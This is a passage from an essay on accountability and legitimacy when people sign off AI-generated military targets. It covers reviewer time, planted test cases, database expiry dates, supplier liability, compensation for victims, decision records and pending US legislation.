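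Blaming a person can also shield the technology from scrutiny. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after a new navigation system let steering control move between stations without the crew realising. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers, according to Crootof and colleagues. Finding the captain at fault made it easier for the Navy to keep the system without explaining why, though it may have had good reasons.

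Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call it "agency laundering" when someone obscures their responsibility by bringing in a technology or process, so that others don't demand an account. Detroit's police chief is a plausible example. So is a commander who lowers the software's threshold to get more targets and then, after a wrong strike, points to the nomination and the analyst's signature.

### Staff work and warrants

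Commanders can reply that they have always signed staff work they did not redo. A general who approves an invasion plan, for example, does not count the fuel trucks. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) partly supports this reply by arguing that AI accelerates a trend that began with long-range artillery but does not fundamentally change the moral structure of war. On this view, any gap in accountability results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices.

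The reply is right about the general, because somebody did count the trucks. When he signs, he relies on a judgment that a junior officer made. But if that officer copied last year's figure and everyone above him relied on it, there is no judgment behind the approval, however many people sign. Armies made this mistake long before they had AI, and the outdated entry at Minab was the work of people. The reply therefore shows that empty approvals are an old fault, but not that they are legitimate.

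A judge who signs a search warrant does not redo the investigation or watch the house herself either. Police officers give her a statement of why they expect to find evidence at a particular address. If she refuses, they have to find better grounds or stay out. If they search the house and bring charges, the defendant can challenge the search in court. The comparison shows that an approval can be valid without the approver repeating the work, but that it needs stated reasons, the power to refuse, and a way to challenge the result later.

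A legitimate decision needs reasons that somebody can inspect. Suppose the police told the judge only that their software had given the address a score of 87. She could not tell whether this was a good reason without knowing what the score was based on and how often the software was wrong about houses. The court in the Houston case wrote that without the company's equations and code, the teachers' scores would remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge".

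A refusal also has to protect the people at that address without moving the danger to others. If the police could replace any address the judge rejected with the one next door, her refusals would at best change which homes they searched without good grounds.

The chance to challenge a decision later is the hardest requirement to meet in war. A family can complain about a search, but if a strike kills the whole family, other survivors, investigators or the reviewers themselves would have to raise the case, and they would first have to learn that something had gone wrong. Because nobody can undo a wrong strike, there is a good argument for demanding more evidence before a planned strike than before a search.

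| Approval | Reasons to inspect | Real option to refuse | Later challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's search warrant | Statement from the police | Yes; police need better grounds | Defendant can contest the search |
| Lavender check, as the officers described it | Little beyond a name and a voice | Yes, but the next target followed at once | Army reportedly stopped assessing strikes on junior militants |
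| The lieutenant's check (hypothetical) | Good photographs, but two minutes | On paper, against a quota | Army decides whether to investigate |
| Reviews in Afghanistan, as Cox described them | Enough for an expert to raise concerns | Yes; several strikes averted | Not described |

The comparison has limits. Some judges sign carelessly, and their warrants mean as little as B.'s approvals. A judge is independent of the police, whereas a reviewer serves the commander who wants the targets. No army could take every target to a court, and a crew defending a ship against missiles cannot wait for anyone to write down reasons. But a strike on a family home that an army has planned since the afternoon is more like a search than like missile defence, at least in the time it allows for thought.

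### Judging in advance

Another reply is that officials made the real judgment before the review, when they tested the software, approved it and set its limits. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, say that military command has no single moral decision-maker. They cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. People who exercise control early have more time to think but know less about the eventual circumstances than those who exercise it in the moment. The researchers think it is usually best to combine early and late control, making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and adjusting them at the last minute.

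Van Diggelen and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes its own. Nobody thinks a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew selected, but the answer is less obvious for an intelligent mine that explodes when it recognises a certain ship's sound, and even less obvious for an unmanned boat that attacks anything it classifies as a threat.

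Whether a sign-off makes the decision legitimate may depend partly on what the machine detects. An enemy warship is a military target whatever its crew are doing, so the officer who sets the mine to respond to a particular engine sound has already made most of the necessary judgement. Lavender's score reportedly measures how closely a man resembles known militants, which is much less closely tied to what makes him a lawful target, since a neighbour, a brother or a civil defence worker may also resemble a militant.

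Suppose 1,000 people are at a concert, and 900 of them climbed over the fence without paying. A man picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being one of the 900, yet most people would object if a court fined him on that basis alone. Legal philosophers call this the gatecrasher paradox. One explanation for the objection is that the figure would be the same if he had a ticket. The finding that 90 per cent of a sample of Lavender's names were affiliated with Hamas has the same weakness as a reason for killing someone on the list. Lavender's score for a man is better evidence because it draws on data about him, but a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell which data. War does not require the proof that a court does, but a killing, unlike a fine, can't be reversed.

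A sample check is a fairly rough way to judge even the whole list. If the sample of several hundred people contained 300, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so between about 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake. Whoever approved the list accepted that range without knowing which people were listed by mistake.

An advance judgment also covers only the system as tested. If the army lowered the threshold on some days, as B. said, and nobody had sampled the people below the old threshold, nobody had judged those people in advance, individually or as a group.

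Within those limits, the reply has some force. If officials have tested software carefully for one kind of target, such as missile launchers in open country, the reviewer may need only to confirm that the target is of that kind and that no civilians are nearby. She might do this in a minute, and her approval would be sound as a check on those two points. But an army that relies on this reply can no longer claim that its reviewers judge each target afresh. It also has to say who made the judgment, and that person will usually outrank the reviewer.

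### Taking responsibility by signing

An officer might also say that she takes responsibility by signing, whether or not she could have known that the target was wrong. This idea comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if we hold the officer who orders the use of such weapons responsible, we will sometimes blame him for things he had no control over (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person can agree to this beforehand. Someone of sufficiently high standing would write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do, even if only the agreement connects him to it. In return, he would enjoy the prestige of the office.

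Having one official agree to answer for every wrong strike has advantages. Blaming him is less unfair because he agreed to take the blame, and he has a strong reason to keep the number of wrong strikes down. Investigators would also not have to search through a chain of people for someone to hold responsible.

But the bargain does not fit a reviewer, who has little prestige to gain and can't easily refuse an order to join the targeting unit. If anyone should accept responsibility in advance for whatever the system does, it is the general or minister who wants the system. Champagne and Tonkens' proposal therefore supports moving blame up the chain of command more than it supports leaving it with the person who signs.

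Accepting responsibility for a strike also does not make it rightful. Suppose a man promises to pay for any window that his neighbour's son breaks. The owners can now claim the money from him, but the boy still has no permission to throw stones. People can take on debts and duties by agreement, but agreeing among themselves cannot give them the right to kill somebody else's family. A general who accepted responsibility for every strike in advance would be answerable for the strike on the house, without giving the army any more right to bomb it.

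### If the software makes fewer mistakes

A defender of algorithmic targeting could argue that what matters is how often the system is wrong, not whether a person reviews its targets. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons could be more accurate than people and so comply better with the laws of war. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds that armed forces mostly combine people with machines, so comparing humans with autonomous weapons does not reflect the choice they face.

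Suppose analysts working without software choose a wrong target 15 per cent of the time, and software does so 10 per cent of the time when reviewers approve its choices without scrutinising them. Over 1,000 strikes, using the software would prevent 50 wrong ones. This is a strong argument for using it, because it would be hard to justify a more legitimate procedure to the people in those 50 buildings who would have died under it.

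However, a lower error rate doesn't always mean fewer wrong strikes. If the software lets the army attack 5,000 targets in the time it once took to attack 1,000, the number of wrong strikes rises from 150 to 500. The army could also combine the software with a careful review, which in the earlier example cut the share of wrong targets from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent. An empty check is therefore better only than the worst alternative. The army also can't know its error rate unless it finds out whom it killed.

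If the software's record is better, that justifies using it, but the sign-off adds nothing to the justification, because the accuracy would be the same if nobody signed. A defender who relies on accuracy therefore concedes that the reviewer's approval isn't what makes the strike legitimate, and claims only that it doesn't need to be.

One could object that accuracy does not give anyone authority. A vigilante who identifies criminals more reliably than the police still has no right to punish them. The comparison is a little unfair to an army at war, which already has some authority to attack. But a good record can show only that the army uses this authority well, not who may decide that one wrong strike in ten is acceptable.

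### Whether a chain of people can decide

A law passed by a parliament is legitimate even though no single member decided it. So it would be strange if a strike could be legitimate only when one person had judged everything about it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for control that apply to the whole system, including the people who design and use it, rather than to one person at the end of the chain. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" requires that the system's behaviour lead back to somebody who understood both the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

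At Minab, the system failed to track the facts. A wall, a football pitch and a school website should have changed how the site was classified, but none of them did. The Lavender testimony is less clear-cut, because tracing may have succeeded if the officers are right that someone senior knew about the error rate and accepted it. But tracking failed, because when a militant gave his phone to his son, the system went on treating whoever carried it as the militant.

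Both conditions concern control, and an army could have excellent control over a system that carries out an unjust policy. For a strike to be legitimate, the people in the chain also need the right to make their decisions. A software engineer who chooses a threshold because it gives a convenient number of targets controls who appears on the list, but nobody authorised him to decide how many innocent people it may contain.

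A strike on a house raises at least four questions. Is the man a militant? Is he at home? Who else is there? Is killing him important enough to justify the danger to them? An intelligence analyst, a drone crew, a civilian-harm specialist and a commander could each answer one. Dividing the work this way is legitimate, and each of them may do their part better than any one person could do all four.

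But nobody may notice how uncertain the answers are when taken together. If each person is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Even if all four were justifiably confident, about a third of their strikes would still rest on at least one wrong answer. Someone therefore has to consider the answers together and know how sure each person was. The commander could do this without redoing anyone's work, much as a judge reads a police statement.

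*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) describes each person and decision on the way to a use of force as a place where accountability can apply or fail to. Judgment can also be exercised or missing at each of these places. A reasonable standard is that people who were able to answer each important question about the target did so, and that someone entitled to decide considered their answers together. Requiring one person to have judged the target is too strict. A chain of decisions that meets the reasonable standard can be legitimate even though no reviewer decided the strike, and a reviewer who honestly answered her one question has contributed to its legitimacy.

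If nobody answered one of the questions, her signature may be worse than a blank. A commander who sees a blank will probably ask who else is in the house, but he may take a signature to mean that somebody has already checked.

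## Proposals to match responsibility to control

An army could give the reviewer as much control as her signature implies, so that the signature doesn't mislead its commanders. It could also hold responsible the people who set her pace, keep her data and chose her software. The first approach takes away the reviewer's best excuse. Once she has recent photographs and half an hour for the review, it becomes fair to blame her for an error she should have caught.

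### More time and fewer targets

The simplest proposal is a minimum review time. The software could, for example, keep the approval button inactive for the first ten minutes. This would also limit how many nominations each reviewer could handle. The lieutenant who had to clear 200 nominations in a shift had about two minutes for each. At ten minutes each, she could review 40, and the army would need five reviewers to clear all 200 in the same shift.

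Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills on military AI. Nearly all require some form of human control, but they do not specify how much time and information a person needs to exercise it. Van Diggelen and colleagues also say that control requires sufficient time, but they do not say how much is sufficient.

Reviewing each target for 30 minutes may require fewer staff than commanders fear. Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, according to Just Security. At that pace, review would take 8,500 hours, or about 18 reviewers a day on twelve-hour shifts. The real number would be higher because reviewers also examine targets they reject. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed about 42 people, but planners had chosen many of those targets long before, so a small team could have done much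 of the work in peacetime.

Delay is a more serious drawback. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that commanders are having to decide much faster because of AI, and the side that decides faster has an advantage in war. A missile launcher may drive away before the minimum review time has passed. Any minimum would therefore need an exception for urgent targets, and a commander in a hurry might call every target urgent. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill suggests a compromise, in which uncertain or unusual outputs go to a person for extra review. But software that relies on an outdated database entry may still give a high confidence score, so the dangerous cases could skip the extra review.

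Extra time also helps reviewers only if they have useful information to examine. Military Times reported that a September 2026 hearing on military AI, held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, opened with a story from Iraq. In 2004 an Army squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. He made eye contact with one, saw panic, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison presumably had only seconds, but he learned more from seeing the man's face than he would have from ten minutes with an old file.

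### Tests with known errors

An army cannot prove that its reviewers are independent by showing how often they overrule the software. A reviewer who rejects targets at random can overrule it more often than a careful one, as the earlier comparison showed. A very low rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. And if commanders demand a certain rate, reviewers can reach it by rejecting a few targets each day for no reason.

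Airport X-ray software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to a real bag, and supervisors count how many the screeners catch. An armed force could likewise slip target nominations into the queue that it knows to be wrong, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, along with some that it knows to be right. It could then estimate how often its reviewers catch the wrong ones and reject the right ones.

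Suppose 20 reviewers each see ten planted errors in a month, and together they catch 120 of the 200. The unit's catch rate is then 60 per cent, give or take about 7 percentage points. For a single reviewer who catches six out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The test is therefore a good way to judge a unit's working conditions, but not an individual reviewer. It could also settle the argument about review time by showing whether reviewers given 30 minutes catch more errors than those given ten.

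Planting one test case for every 20 real ones would add about 5 per cent to the workload. The greater risk is that a planted target reaches a launch crew, so the system would have to block it automatically after sign-off. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, and the test covers only mistakes somebody has already thought of.

Going by Just Security's descriptions, none of the bills requires this. Senator Adam Schiff's bill comes closest. It includes tests in realistic settings with civilians present and an assessment of how people and machines work together. At the September hearing, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, also asked for testing under realistic time pressure.

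### Responsibility for the pace, the data and the software

Schiff's bill would designate a commander to answer, under military and international law, for each attack or class of attacks. An army could also require the commander to sign for the pace, stating how many nominations he expects in a day, how many people will review them and what error rate he accepts. Someone should have to sign for the pace if it is a choice, and Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, described it as one when he told Lyngaas that the story is about how fast one chooses to "run with scissors".

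A commander who has to sign for the pace of strikes might become more cautious and let real military targets escape. The commander might also lack control over the pace. If a president has demanded a thousand strikes on the first day, a colonel who signs for that pace is a moral crumple zone too, just a more senior one than the reviewer. Whoever decided the pace has to be the one who signs, and politicians are unlikely to volunteer to do so.

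A simple remedy would be to give each entry in the target database an expiry date. The entry would also name the office responsible for it and the date when someone last compared it with recent images, and no expired entry could go on a strike list. The entry for the school in Minab, which was about ten years out of date, would have needed a new check. If a database held 50,000 sites and each took an hour to check, a yearly check of them all would take about 28 full-time analysts. Staff who fell behind could change the dates without looking at the images, which would move the problem of signing off without a real review to another office. Random checks would discourage this.

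The official who approves the software should have to state what it is good enough for. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy dropped to 30 per cent in snow. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgment and let the defence secretary waive the ban only if the system makes no more errors than trained people. The same standard could apply to software that nominates targets, and the early version of Maven would have failed it.

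Such a standard delays useful software, and officials can lower it by comparing the software with tired, rushed analysts. Officials should also have to test the software together with its reviewers, because an army uses both to choose targets. Good reviewers could make mediocre software acceptable, but they might become careless when the software is good.

Suppliers are harder to hold liable. Porter and colleagues set out the usual grounds for liability in common-law countries. A company may be liable for negligence if it breached a duty of care and so caused the harm, or for a defective product even if it was not careless. It may also owe duties under its contract, but normally only to the customer, so the family of someone killed in a strike could not sue on the Pentagon's contract with Palantir. Since the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company that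 builds military equipment to government-approved specifications generally has a defence against claims over the design, provided it warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A duty to warn may be the most useful requirement to place on a supplier. Before delivery, the supplier would list what the software does not check, such as the age of an intelligence entry, and the government could withhold payment if the list turned out to be incomplete. Suppliers would probably raise their prices and might produce hundreds of warnings that no reviewer has time to read, so the important ones need to appear on the reviewer's screen.

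Porter and colleagues also cite a stricter proposal from medicine, that until product liability law changes, hospitals should use only tools that present information and make no recommendations. An army that followed this proposal would give up ranked lists of targets, which are much of the reason for buying the software.

### Writing the duties down first

These duties are easier to enforce if everyone knows them before a strike. Porter and colleagues offer a way to map them, starting from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. Responsibility can mean that the actor caused the occurrence, had a duty connected with it, is legally liable for it, or is morally responsible for it. An AI system can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame.

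The method is illustrated with an invented accident. A crewless cargo ship loses contact with its remote operator on shore and switches to its own collision-avoidance system. Salt covers the poorly maintained cameras, the software fails to classify an approaching vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. An investigator first maps the causes of the deaths, then adds each person's duties, and only then considers liability and blame. The remote operator had a duty to change course but could not do so without a connection, so that failure was not his fault. He might still be to blame if he could have warned the other crew and did not. The map also shows why a claimant's lawyer may focus on the cameras, since poor maintenance is easier to prove than a fault inside the software.

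An army can use the same map in advance, starting with the duties. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for a fair duty: it should be clear, suit the circumstances, be achievable with the support the person has, and not conflict with her other duties. The lieutenant's duty to compare every nomination with recent photographs meets the first two criteria. It fails the third because she had two minutes, and the fourth because she also had to clear 200 targets. An army that mapped her duties honestly would have found this problem before the house was bombed.

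| Who | Duty | What this person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Office that keeps the database | Compare every entry with recent images before it expires | Enough analysts, and a way for others to report changes |
| Official who approves the software | State which kinds of target it may nominate, with the error rate for each | Test results from realistic conditions |
| Supplier | List what the software does not check, and report faults found later | Access to reports of errors |
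| Commander | Set the pace, the number of reviewers and the time for each check | Honest figures on how many errors reviewers catch |
| Reviewer | Compare each nomination with recent evidence, and refuse it if she cannot | Time, images, and no penalty for refusing |

The method does not settle who should have which duty, or how much each cause should count towards blame. Porter and colleagues deliberately treat the nearest cause of the collision as no more important than a decision made years earlier. The people who draw an army's map will usually outrank the reviewer, and could assign most of the duties to her. An outsider could use the four criteria to object, but only if the army shares the map.

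### Paying the victims without finding a culprit

A state could compensate families whenever its strike kills civilians by mistake, without proof that a particular person was at fault or that the army broke the law. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar and co-author of *Humans in the Loop*, has proposed a law of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation.

Paying families without requiring proof of fault removes some of the pressure to find someone to blame, since their compensation no longer depends on it. It could also make careful review look cheap compared with the payments it prevents. In the earlier example, out of 1,000 nominations, a reviewer who barely checked let 95 wrong targets through, while a careful one let 40 through. If each wrong strike cost the state $1 million and careful review took 30 minutes per nomination, 500 hours of work would save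 $55 million, or $110,000 an hour.

Compensation for civilian deaths would come from the treasury, so the commander who set the pace might not notice it. Charging it to his command's budget would give him a reason to care, but also a reason to deny that the dead were civilians. A government can avoid paying at all by denying that it carried out the strike, as Trump did after Minab. Some people will also object that a fixed price makes killing civilians a business expense. Compensation alone does have that weakness, so it cannot replace an investigation into how the mistake happened.

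### What an investigator needs to know

To reconstruct an approval, an investigator needs a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, including the date of every photograph and phone record. A copy of the current database is not enough, because somebody may have corrected it since the strike.

She also needs the exact version of the software, its settings and its original output. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that a small change in the input can substantially change a statistical AI system's output. If the army has since updated the model, running it again may produce a score the reviewer never saw.

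The log should show which items the reviewer opened and how long she had the file open. That time is only an upper limit on how long she spent examining it, since she may have been doing something else. The log should also name everyone who could have refused the target, and record whether anyone did and whether a colleague then approved it anyway. The investigator also needs the orders that set the quota and the score at which the software nominates a target. Without them, the investigator will have a detailed record of the reviewer's actions but no information about the person who set her workload.

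Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-risk uses of AI. Just Security points out that the bills give little guidance on what these records must contain. Storage is cheap, but a file of everything an army knew about its targets would be very valuable to an enemy, so most of it would have to stay secret for years. An independent inspector with a security clearance could read it in the meantime.

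### What Congress has heard and done

Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that a person supervising several systems may not notice a wrong recommendation before it does harm. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wanted the Pentagon to check after its operations whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. He also warned against treating AI as the source of every problem, since people decide before the software runs how much civilian harm is acceptable.

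Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part in each incident. This would take little effort, but the report is a weak basis for it. Zahn (2026) writes in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the American military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general also found in May that funding had ended for the platform that managed civilian harm data. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments.

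In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The choice of questions matters because officials can answer some without revealing much. *Question for Hegseth* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that in March House Democrats asked Hegseth whether a human verified that the Minab school was a target, and at what point people review AI output. An official could truthfully reply that a person verified it, even if that reviewer had spent 20 seconds on an old entry. Legislators would learn more by asking how long the reviewer had, what she saw and what would have happened if she had refused.

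These proposals are most likely to become law through the annual defence bill. The Senate committee's version requires training in how to question and override AI, and a repository of failures. The House version would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force. That extension would probably cover the lieutenant's software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change".

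Both versions also address the unreleased report on Minab. The House text requires the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times. That leaves a loophole, because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete and says the investigation is still going on. The Senate draft would seek to compel the release of this report and other investigations into civilian harm.

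Neither version is law. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on its own because a motion to take it up failed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff began working on a joint text in September, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes enactment as likely, though a veto is possible. Negotiations were continuing in early December. If no bill becomes law by 3 January 2027, both versions expire, and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will have to start again.

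### Whether this lets reviewers off

Some officers will reasonably worry that reviewers who expect protection will stop trying, so a fair scheme would protect those who make honest mistakes but still punish recklessness and false records. American aviation has a similar rule. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but a deliberate violation is not protected.

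For this to work in targeting, the form needs a third option besides "approve" and "reject", such as "not verified". A reviewer with only two minutes could then truthfully report that she had not verified the target, and a commander who attacked anyway would have to sign for the decision himself. It would be fair to punish a reviewer who had that option and still recorded a check she had not made. The lieutenant did not have it, but she would still deserve some penalty for signing without trying to open the photographs, and so would the officer who set her quota.

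The same rule applies higher in the chain of command. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If the reports are true and the commanders understood the warnings, they consciously risked other people's lives, and their rank should not protect them.

### Blame and legitimacy

A proposal helps with blame if it makes penalties more likely to fall on people who had control. It helps with legitimacy if it increases the chance that somebody entitled to judge the target really did so, or that others can challenge the decision later.

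| Proposal | Blame | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time and a cap on nominations | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer has good evidence |
| Tests with known errors | Partly: they show what a unit could have caught | Yes |
| A named commander who signs for the pace | Yes | No |
| Expiry dates in the target database | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of software for specific kinds of target | Yes | Partly, as a judgment made in advance |
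| Supplier liability | Yes | No |
| Responsibility map | Yes | No |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Partly: it eases the search for a culprit | No |
| Decision records and published investigations | Yes | Yes, because they allow a later challenge |

An army that will accept only one of these proposals should keep proper records, because without them nobody can tell whether the others are working.
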